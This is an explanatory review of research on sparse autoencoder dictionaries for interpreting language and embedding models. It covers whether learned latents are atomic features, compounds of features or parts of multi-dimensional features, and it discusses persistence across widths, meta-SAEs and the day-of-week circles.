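The proof starts from the dictionary of the *m* most common atoms. Its error is at most *K* · *T*(*m*), so a near-optimal dictionary must also have a small error when the tail is small. If an atom's frequency is much larger than this error, the near-optimal dictionary must accurately reconstruct most of the inputs that contain the atom. Peng and colleagues show that whenever a dictionary accurately reconstructs the inputs made from a set of *K* atoms, a set of *K* latents spans almost the same subspace. Two such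 sets of atoms might be {tree, sidewalk} and {tree, car}. They share only "tree", so the corresponding sets of latents share exactly one latent, which must point in almost the same direction as "tree".

This argument works only if "tree" sometimes occurs without "sidewalk". The theorem therefore assumes that whenever one atom is active, any other given atom has at least some fixed probability of being absent. If two atoms always occurred together in the training data, there would be no way to tell them apart from the data. The theorem also assumes that exactly *K* atoms are active on each input and that their strengths vary smoothly over a range. A feature that is only on or off would violate the assumption about strengths.

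The guarantee covers only common atoms. If *p*ᵢ is proportional to *i*^(−α), with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows in proportion to *m*^(1 − 1/α), so the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks as the dictionary widens. For α = 2, widening a dictionary from 4,096 to 131,072 latents multiplies its size by 32 but the number of guaranteed atoms by only about 5.7 (the square root of 32). For a slower decline, such as α = 0.8, the theorem guarantees nothing.

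A third theorem deals with hierarchies, where one feature never occurs without another, as "dog" never occurs without "animal". It considers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary contains one latent that fires with the parent and one for each child. But the theorem does not determine the columns, because for a parent *p*, a child *c* and any λ ≥ 0,

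*z*ₚ**a**ₚ + *z*꜀**a**꜀ = (*z*ₚ + λ*z*꜀)**a**ₚ + *z*꜀(**a**꜀ − λ**a**ₚ).

Both sides use two latents, and each latent fires on the same inputs on both sides, but the child's direction differs between them. So in a hierarchy, the theory determines when each feature is present but not which direction represents it.

### Persistence across widths

If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a narrow dictionary should reappear in every wider one. Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2, which has 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which has 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search system can compare texts. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK dictionaries at nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. They allowed 32 active latents at widths up to 4,096, 64 from 8,192 to 32,768,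 and 128 at the two largest widths.

They then compared each dictionary with every wider one, pairing as many latents as possible one to one. Two latents could be paired only if their columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent counted as persistent if it had a partner in every wider dictionary. The results below include a control in which the team retrained the narrower dictionary with 128 active latents.

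| Width | Wider dictionaries compared | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

If splitting replaced every broad latent with narrower ones, these numbers should be far lower. The result also held when the team compared activations instead of columns. At a correlation threshold of 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents at width 4,096 were persistent. A Gemini dictionary trained from a different random seed gave 72.7% instead of 72.6%, although dictionaries from different seeds do not fully agree. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, though this was less clear at the smallest widths.

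Peng and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and tried a stricter rule that discarded any pair with a competing partner. They did not compare persistence with a random or shuffled baseline. Random directions could not explain the result, since the best match for a given column among 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.08. A more serious possibility is that all the dictionaries find the same dense clusters in the texts, whether or not the model treats them as units. The atomic theory has not been tested with a control like the one Bricken and colleagues used in 2023 to address a similar worry. They trained a dictionary on a language model whose weights they had shuffled and, apart from latents for single tokens, could make little sense of what the dictionary learned.

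A threshold of 0.7 is also too low to distinguish atoms from compounds. If "pet" and "cat" have perpendicular directions, an equal mixture has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so a compound latent in a narrow dictionary could count as a match for either atom in a wider one. A match only has to be within about 46 degrees of the original latent, so a latent's matches in two wider dictionaries could be perpendicular to each other.

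The theory does not predict a particular percentage either, because the constant *C* is unknown. Persistence near zero would have been strong evidence against it, but 40% would have fit the theory as well as 70%.

### Agreement across training data

If the most common atoms enter the dictionary first, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. The team tested this by training dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One was the full set, two came from dividing 12 of its datasets by whether they used Wikipedia, and two came from dividing the same 12 at random. Between 26% and 59% of a dictionary's columns had a match in the dictionary for another collection. For principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

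The comparison suggests that sparse dictionaries depend less on their training data than principal components do. But principal components are a weak baseline, because components with similar variances can rotate into one another after a small change in the data. Only two of the ten pairs of collections shared no datasets, and the dictionaries being compared describe the same model, so some agreement would be likely even without atoms.

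When the researchers compared a matched latent with an unmatched one from the same dictionary, the matched one was more common in 84% to 93% of cases. They used the lower of each latent's frequencies in the two collections. The recovery principle implies this result, but common latents also receive more training examples, which could make them more stable for other reasons.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, also predicted that dictionaries for different embedding models would share features. At width 131,072, the later paper reports about 11,000 pairs of Gemini and Nemotron latents whose activations correlated at 0.7 or higher, roughly 8% of each dictionary, and about 27,000 pairs at a threshold of 0.5. The matches include specific topics such as trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. They show that two models can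 share many concepts, though most latents in either dictionary had no close counterpart in the other.

### Parents and children

The hierarchical theorem predicts that wide dictionaries contain both broad features and their subdivisions. Peng and colleagues tested this on 200,000 English words labeled by first letter and first two letters, about 69,000 cities labeled by country and continent, and 123,495 species labeled by every rank from kingdom to genus. For each label, they chose the best single latent and threshold on half the data and measured its F1 score on the other half.

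At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072. The number of parent and child pairs in which both had a good latent also rose with width. Broad categories therefore do not generally disappear from wide dictionaries. For the city labels, however, the team embedded questions such as what continent a city is in, because no dictionary at any width could reliably identify the continent from the city's name alone.

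They also looked for hierarchies without using labels, by finding pairs of latents where one usually fires when the other does but also fires on many other texts. The widest Gemini dictionary had 114,762 such pairs after they removed links that skipped levels. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

These results show that broad and narrow latents coexist, but not that each is indivisible. A latent can score well as a detector for "jazz" even when its column contains part of "music".

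### Mixtures that later separate

Some latents in narrow dictionaries combine several concepts. One of the 4,096 Gemini latents fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Peng and colleagues call such latents molecules, which they define as weighted sums of atomic directions, and predict that they will separate as dictionaries widen.

Their basic example has a parent atom, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog". Suppose the three directions are perpendicular and each atom has strength 1 when present, so a text about a cat has the activation **pet** + **cat**. The best dictionary then depends on how many latents are available for these three atoms.

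| Latents for the family | Columns, before scaling to length 1 | Latents that fire on a cat text | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2**pet** + **cat** + **dog** | The only one | Approximate |
| 2 | **pet** + **cat**; **pet** + **dog** | The first | Exact |
| 3 | **pet**; **cat**; **dog** | "Pet" and "cat" | Exact |

With one latent, the dictionary has a detector for all pets, but with two it has no general detector because each latent fires on only one kind of pet. With three latents, the general detector returns. Peng and colleagues call this disappearance at middle widths mesoscale splitting.

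They found the same pattern in Gemini latents for words beginning with "a". At each width, they took the latent that best detected these words and measured how often it fired on words with particular second letters.

| Width | Active latents allowed | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

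At the middle width, the general "a" latent no longer fired on the "ab", "ap" and "as" words, which is an instance of absorption. Separate latents fired on them instead, and each one's column was mainly its two-letter direction plus a smaller amount of the general "a" direction.

The latents for "a" words returned as width increased, but the number of active latents also rose, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues also allowed the narrower dictionaries 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. This result weakens the evidence for their claim that increasing width recovers lost parent latents.

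The pet example shows why a larger dictionary may not be enough to recover atomic features. The two-latent dictionary reconstructs every text exactly with one active latent, whereas the separate atoms need two. If the sparsity constraint allowed only one active latent for the family, the dictionary would keep the mixtures even with room for a third latent. The mixtures are exact only because the strengths are fixed. If the strength of "pet" varied independently of the strength of "cat", no single column could reproduce every combination. The hierarchical theorem assumes this kind of variation, which does not follow from every cat being a pet.

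The molecular model can explain an older finding. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, divided the latents of wider dictionaries into two groups. Latents in the first group carry information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and those in the second express information it already had, but more sparsely. The first group could be newly recovered atoms, and the second could include the parts of former molecules.

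Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that related latents cluster because true features with similar effects on the model's output have similar directions. Peng and colleagues suggest instead that the latents in a cluster are molecules with an atom in common, and that the similarity should fade once the atoms separate. Among the columns for "a" prefixes, the median similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, although the number of active latents also doubled.

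These analyses use the 131,072 latents of the widest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so they cannot test whether those latents are themselves compounds. Reconstructing the "transform" latent accurately took 17 of the widest dictionary's columns, some possibly with negative weights, but the interpretable account uses only the five largest positive terms. Leask and colleagues also break latents into parts, by training small dictionaries (meta-SAEs) on the columns of larger ones, but they take the result as evidence against atomic latents.

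### Sparsity, training and other kinds of network

The recovery principle assumes that the analyst knows *K*, the number of active atoms, which no one does for a real model. Peng and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial activations with 512 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and exactly 8 atoms active at a time. Dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees and tolerated some error in the sparsity setting. With the correct setting and α = 1.6, 94% to 96% of latents had activation matches in every wider dictionary, at a threshold of 0.8. Dictionaries of 4,096 latents trained on real activations reached only 60% to 66%, even at the looser threshold of 0.7. When the dictionaries trained on artificial activations had far too few active latents, activation matches declined more than column matches, so a stable direction does not imply that a latent keeps firing on the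 same inputs.

Because *K* is unknown, the theory is hard to refute. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge had close neighbors for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues infer that these latents are molecules and that the sparsity penalty was too strong. That may be right, but without an independent way to determine *K*, one could explain any compound latent in any wide dictionary the same way.

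The experiments also don't show a width at which the dictionary runs out of atoms. If *M* is finite, a dictionary with more than *M* latents should leave some unused. The widest Gemini dictionary did have many dead latents at first, but the researchers quadrupled the weight of a loss term that revives them, and this change would hide such a limit. Some methods do leave capacity unused. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the weights of a small language model, instead of its activations, into simple parts. Only about 10,000 of the 38,912 parts it allowed for stayed in use, though that number also depends on the method's penalties.

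The theorem also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested what training finds when the true features are known. The activations had 64 dimensions and came from 256 features, of which an average of 4 to 8 were active. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features, and only 0.42% of features had their own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. The dictionaries with 256 latents used roughly 75 to 120 of them at a time. Doubling the width raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, a larger effect than any change in the penalty.

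These failures show that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence of recovery, even when the features exist and the dictionary has room for all of them. They do not contradict the recovery principle, which applies only to codes with at most *K* active latents. A TopK autoencoder would have enforced such a limit. Plascencia does not present the failures as proof that recovery is impossible.

Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of a language model as a natural next test. Later layers read and change the residual stream, so researchers can switch a latent off and see whether the model's predictions change as expected. The persistence results come from embeddings, which are the model's final output. No later layer reads them, so the results cannot show whether a network uses the recovered features as units. No published reply to the theory seems to have appeared by early December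 2026.

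## The case that learned features are compounds

Peng and colleagues expect mixed latents to separate as a dictionary widens, but Leask and colleagues argue that widening can also join features that a narrower dictionary kept apart. They imagine a network that represents three colors (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square), and inputs that each show one colored shape. A dictionary of six latents, one per color and one per shape, describes any input with two active latents, while a dictionary of nine latents, one per color-shape combination, needs only one.

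Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1 when present. A blue square then has the activation **blue** + **square**, whose length is √2. Separate latents for blue and square give an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent whose column points along **blue** + **square** gives √2, about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, so a dictionary of the nine combinations has a lower loss under either an L0 or an L1 penalty. The advantage is just as large when all nine combinations are equally common and an object's color gives no information about its shape.

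If the strengths vary, the combined latent no longer reconstructs the input exactly. For a color of strength *a* and a shape of strength *b*, it leaves a squared error of (*a* − *b*)²/2. With strengths of 1.2 and 0.8, that error is 0.08, while the L1 total still falls from 2 to 1.41. If we ignore shrinkage, the combined latent has the lower loss at λ = 1, where it reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59, but not at λ = 0.1, where it reduces the penalty by 0.059.

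Combinations also require more latents. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, separate features need 200 latents and combinations need 10,000, so compounds should become more common as dictionaries widen. The example leaves out colors and shapes that occur alone, which give separate latents their advantage in the theory of Peng and colleagues. But even with those inputs included, a dictionary of 15 latents could hold the nine combinations of three colors and three shapes plus the six separate features, and still describe every input with one active latent.

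### Predictions from 2024

Before the experiments on language models, Demian Till argued in a forum post that an L1 penalty would push autoencoders toward common combinations of features. Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the idea in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), using a tiny network with four features, *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁ and *y*₂. Every input contained one *x* and one *y*. The network compressed them into two dimensions, with the two *x* features at opposite ends of one axis and the two *y* features at opposite ends of the other. Autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, such as *x*₂ + *y*₁, at nearly every learning rate and penalty weight. A penalty on similar columns didn't help, because the diagonals are as far apart as the axes.

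Commenters on the post objected that the diagonals were a natural description of this data. In the first dataset, the two features on an input always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. Anders conceded that the autoencoders in that case were not really learning composed features. In the second dataset, the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the activations filled a square. Both the four diagonal columns and the four axis columns can reconstruct every point in the square, but the diagonal columns have an average L1 penalty about 6% lower. Most inputs need two active latents either way, so the diagonal columns rotate the axes without the saving in the blue-square example.

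In a third dataset, where 75% of inputs contained a single feature, more autoencoders found the true features, but not reliably. At equal reconstruction, the axes now have a lower average L1 penalty than the diagonals, about 0.63 compared with 0.77. The autoencoders that still learned diagonals had therefore failed to find the better solution, which is a problem with training rather than with the penalty. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to find the true features again in larger problems, because two sets of *N* features have *N*² pairs and each pair becomes rare. They were less sure about pairs of features that nearly always occur together.

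Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, also predicted compounds. Leask and colleagues cite them for foreseeing the effect of the sparsity penalty, but the paper's argument is about how the network itself might combine features. Adding the vectors for a duck and a capybara cannot record which one is sitting on the other. A network might record this by multiplying each number in one vector by each number in the other and compressing the result. If the two vectors draw on the same *m* features, the result draws on *m*² combinations, each with its own direction. Wattenberg and Viégas point to the 2023 dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which had separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. They hoped that researchers could factor such latents into more primitive ones.

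The two causes would produce different dictionary columns. If a compound column is a sum of its parts, the columns for "blue square" and "blue circle" share the blue component and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the network multiplies features, the two columns share no blue component and are nearly perpendicular whenever "square" and "circle" are. The experiments on language models test for shared components, so they can detect only compounds that are sums.

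### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

| Latents | Average active latents | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

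The team used the stitching method of Bussmann and Leask to separate latents that add information from those that only re-express it. They took a latent from the wider dictionary and added its output to the narrower dictionary's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplied missing information. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already covered that part of the activation, and the sum now includes it twice.

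The team could not test every possible combination of latents, so it sorted the latents by their columns. A latent is "novel" if its column has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column of the narrower dictionary. Otherwise it is a "reconstruction" latent. For two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, the team set the threshold at 0.4.

The narrowest dictionary has 768 latents and the next has 1,536, of which 657 have no close match in the narrowest. One of these novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the narrowest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the narrowest dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than when it is silent, while the wider dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the narrowest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. Moving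 to the full 1,536-latent dictionary cuts it by 18%, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement.

Reconstruction latents overlap with latents already in place, so they cannot simply be added. Instead, the researchers linked every pair of columns above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, the researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288.

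The novel latents show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, which Peng and colleagues also expect. The evidence for compounds comes from the swapped groups, where some wide latents closely matched several narrow ones, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square". If widening only split latents, each wide latent would come from one narrow latent.

The 0.7 threshold makes the two categories less informative than their names suggest. The team chose it after looking at the data, and it divides a continuous range of similarities, from near-duplicates to a long tail of latents without close matches. Even between two dictionaries of the same width, about 6% of latents fall below it. The threshold can also label compounds as novel. An equal mixture of two perpendicular columns, as in the "pet" and "cat" example, just passes it, but an equal mixture of three has a similarity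 of 0.58 with each and counts as novel, although it adds no new direction. The Einstein latent, from the dictionary of 49,152, has a similarity of at most 0.39 with any column in the dictionary of 3,072, so it would also count as novel.

### A dictionary of the dictionary

The team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's decoder columns to find out what a latent consists of. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask had introduced this method, the meta-SAE, in a 2024 forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Each training example is one column of the original dictionary, not text or activations, and the meta-SAE reconstructs that column as a sum of a few of its own columns, called meta-latents.

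The main experiment trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 columns of the second-widest GPT-2 dictionary, with an average of four meta-latents active for each column. Each meta-latent therefore contributes to about 85 columns on average, so few can specialize in a single one. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the columns.

Six meta-latents were active for the Einstein latent, with these strengths: science and scientists (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomical terms (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words beginning with a capital E (0.19). They fit Einstein loosely, since electricity was not the center of his work and the last concerns spelling. If the six directions were perpendicular, they would account for about 37% of the column's squared length. The post acknowledges that "Einstein is greater than the sum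 of his meta-latents" and that the remainder may be unique to him or may divide further.

Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions make sense in general. They had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, describe each latent and meta-latent. Then, for each of 1,000 latents, they gave it the descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match of topic was often enough to find the right one.

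Meta-latents also help describe splitting. In one case, a latent for the word "talk" contained a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next wider dictionary, several narrower latents replaced it. Most of these had more parts, combining the same meta-latent with others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for commands. However, this meta-SAE was trained on all eight dictionaries at once. A latent that recurs at several widths appears several times in that training data, which makes it more likely to get its own meta-latent.

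Most meta-latents also resemble latents that an ordinary narrow dictionary learns from activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's columns with the most similar columns from narrower dictionaries and retrained its encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that wide latents are compositions of narrower dictionaries' latents. Meta-latents are therefore probably no more atomic than a narrow dictionary's latents, and the team does not claim to have found the true atoms.

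### Related directions without compounds

Columns can share components for reasons other than composition. In a large cluster where every pair of columns has a cosine similarity of 0.5, one meta-latent pointing to the cluster's center accounts for half of each column's squared length. Compounds that share a part, such as "blue square" and "blue circle", form a cluster like this. But a network could also place indivisible features close together, for example because they have similar effects on its output, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured. The columns nearest to the Einstein latent's column in the same dictionary have similarities of 0.43 to 0.50 with it, and they include those for physics and Edison.

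A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that even an idealized dictionary might allow a smaller, somewhat lossy meta-SAE, as long as the meta-SAE could ignore rare properties with little increase in error. The commenter also asked for a mathematical statement of what the latents were supposed to satisfy. One author replied that an idealized dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was not sure that such a dictionary was possible or desirable.

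The GPT-2 dictionary clearly fails the standard in this reply. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of the squared length of a random column. Training the directions would raise that figure, but probably nowhere near the observed 55%, so the columns share a great deal of structure. The reply depends on the disputed assumption that a dictionary of atomic features would not share this much structure. Training meta-SAEs on artificial dictionaries of known atoms, some with clustered directions and some without, would test this directly.

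Another commenter pointed out that a meta-SAE gives every column equal weight, no matter how often that column's latent fires. It should therefore divide rare concepts more finely, and common ones more coarsely, than an ordinary dictionary of the same width.

How much structure a meta-SAE finds also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares BatchTopK dictionaries with nested Matryoshka ones, using meta-SAEs that had a quarter as many latents as the dictionary they decomposed, with four active on average. At the largest width, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK columns and 42% in the Matryoshka columns. The gap grew with width because the BatchTopK figure rose while the Matryoshka figure stayed about the same. The two designs should have given similar figures if the overlap came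 only from how the network arranges its features, so some of it evidently comes from training, as the composition argument predicts. The remaining 42% could come from further compounds or from real similarity between features.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the meta-SAE during training to discourage compounds. The main autoencoder and a small meta-SAE train in turns, and the main one pays a penalty for each column **d**ᵢ that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

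exp( −‖**d**ᵢ − **d̂**ᵢ‖² / σ² ),

where **d̂**ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades as the error grows. In a dictionary of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. It also raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance. In return, the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary dictionary, so the average gain was far from uniform.

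Levinson's examples are also a different kind of mixture from a "blue square" latent, which responds only when two features occur together. One of Levinson's latents fired on the word "too" when it meant either "excessively" or "also", and the penalty separated the two senses. The original latent had an interpretability score of 0.727, while its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174, so the separation did not make this case easier to describe. The strongest penalty made reconstruction much worse and increased the correlation between latents. Levinson attributes this to forcing apart columns whose similarity reflects real structure in the data.

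### Whether the network uses the parts

Meta-SAEs analyze the weights of an autoencoder that the language model never uses. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from a feature being present in the activations to its explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top of the scale require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behavior. The decomposition of Einstein's column gives no direct evidence even of presence. Similarity between columns can't show whether GPT-2 represents "scientist" and "German" separately when it processes Einstein's name, because that depends on the model's activations.

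The 2024 post includes a small intervention on GPT-2 small, which places Tokyo in Japan and Asia and gives its language as Japanese and its currency as the yen. When the team switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris latent, all four answers changed to those for Paris. The team then edited only part of the Tokyo latent, removing its meta-latents for cities, names starting with T and references to Japan, and adding one for features of Romance languages. The model's answers for language and currency changed to French and the euro, but its answers for country and continent were still Japan and Asia.

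This is evidence that the parts can have separate effects, but the effects do not match the labels well. The model still placed Tokyo in Japan after the team removed the meta-latent for Japan, although it favored Japan over France by much less than before. In another edit, adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us" was enough to make the model place Tokyo in France. The team found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and could not change every combination of attributes. They describe the test as an informal case study and did not measure whether the edits damaged the model in other ways.

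### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues used two kinds of benchmark to support their advice to try several dictionary widths. In the first, they used a single latent to predict known properties of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a product review. The best width varied across datasets, with no consistent trend. In the second, they removed the latents for one concept and measured whether a classifier for that concept lost accuracy while classifiers for other concepts did not. Wider dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not every increase in width lowered performance.

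Researchers who follow the advice to match width to task still have to run the comparison before they know which width to choose. The evidence comes from two small language models, and the team did not study dictionaries with millions of latents. Peng and colleagues would attribute the compounds to dictionaries that are too narrow or too sparse. If they are right, better settings might remove the need to match width to task.

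The choice of width would be less of a problem under a looser definition of "atomic". Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns effects to it directly, without dividing it further at the chosen level of detail. So the Einstein latent can be atomic in an explanation of how a model recalls facts about physicists and compound in an explanation of how it represents nationality. Levinson likewise allows that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry. This definition suits an analyst with a particular question, but it doesn't settle whether the network itself represents Einstein as one thing or several.

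## The case that the real units are groups of features

Calling a latent for Einstein either an atom or a compound assumes that the network's basic units are single directions. Some properties don't fit on a single direction, which can only express more or less of one thing. Hue, for example, runs from red through green and blue back to red, a loop that fits in a plane. If a network uses such a plane as one unit, a latent marks only a region of it, such as the greens.

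### When a plane counts as one feature

Any two directions span a plane, so identifying a two-dimensional feature requires a test that distinguishes it from a pair of one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a *d*-dimensional feature as a function that assigns *d* numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits these numbers into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, never occur together.

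Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible because, however you rotate the axes, the two coordinates depend on each other and are both nonzero at almost every point. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

Real activations satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the team measures how reducible each feature is. For independence, it finds the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. For the other condition, in a plane, it finds the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. A circle with only seven occupied positions looks more reducible on this second measure than one might expect, because if the seven are equally common, a line through any two of them already contains 29% of the points.

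### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features by grouping the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by similarity. They reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the results in two-dimensional projections. The clusters for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order, and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The team found few other multi-dimensional features that it could interpret, and didn't know whether few exist or the method misses them.

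The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the team then fitted a plane in which the seven days lay on a circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, the plane from the dictionary cluster worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations.

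The patching shows that a position in the plane is enough for later layers to identify the day. But seven separate day features with directions in one plane would produce the same result, so the patching doesn't show that the plane is indivisible. The team also tried positions at other angles and distances from the center, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. Because an answer must name one of seven days, this result can't show whether positions between the days represent anything in the model.

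### Twelve correlated features in a small space

A circle can also arise from features that are one-dimensional by construction. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that small networks make correlated features perpendicular if they have room, and otherwise place them close together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues studied the same effect with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. An autoencoder compresses this list to 1,000 numbers and reconstructs it through a ReLU.

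Each month was a separate on-or-off input, yet the twelve learned directions formed a circle when the researchers projected them onto a plane. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the network uses these correlations. When "December" and "Christmas" appear together, the overlap between their directions helps to reconstruct both, so interference is useful instead of harmful. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Two numbers could hardly encode twelve on-or-off values that accurately, so the directions probably span more dimensions than the two in the projection.

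Whether the features form a circle also depends on how much the network must compress them. Given twelve artificial features whose correlations form a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions when it had 6 to 10, and perpendicular to one another when it had 12.

Prieto and colleagues explain only some circles and maps this way. They trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair occurred only once, so the network had no correlations between cities to exploit. A linear probe could still read the coordinates of cities it had not trained on, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. This network has the map because it uses the coordinates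 to calculate its answers.

The researchers therefore suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its members occur together. For months in a language model, this check can't show whether there is one two-dimensional feature or twelve one-dimensional ones, because neighboring months occur together in text and the model also has to calculate with their order. The definition of irreducibility can't show this either, since it depends only on where the points lie. If twelve one-dimensional features occur one at a time and are compressed into a plane, they produce the same points as one two-dimensional feature.

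### Seven days or a continuous ring

If the days of the week form a continuous feature, positions between the days should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the days behave more like seven separate states in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models.

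They first moved a day's activation at layer 2 in equal steps around a smooth curve through the seven days. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed more smoothly, which explains why Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth behavior when steering at a late layer.

The positions between days didn't represent the time of day. Clock times moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as far as phrases such as "notably dusty" did, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along an early–late direction outside the plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The positions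 also didn't represent uncertainty. "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation toward the center along one day's spoke, not around the ring toward the other day.

These results weaken the best-known example of a multi-dimensional feature, because seven latents, one per day, would miss little except the order of the days. The results may not apply to colors or temperatures, which are continuous. Days are especially likely to have separate states, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's predictions of day names account for part of the step-like pattern.

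### Counting characters along a curve

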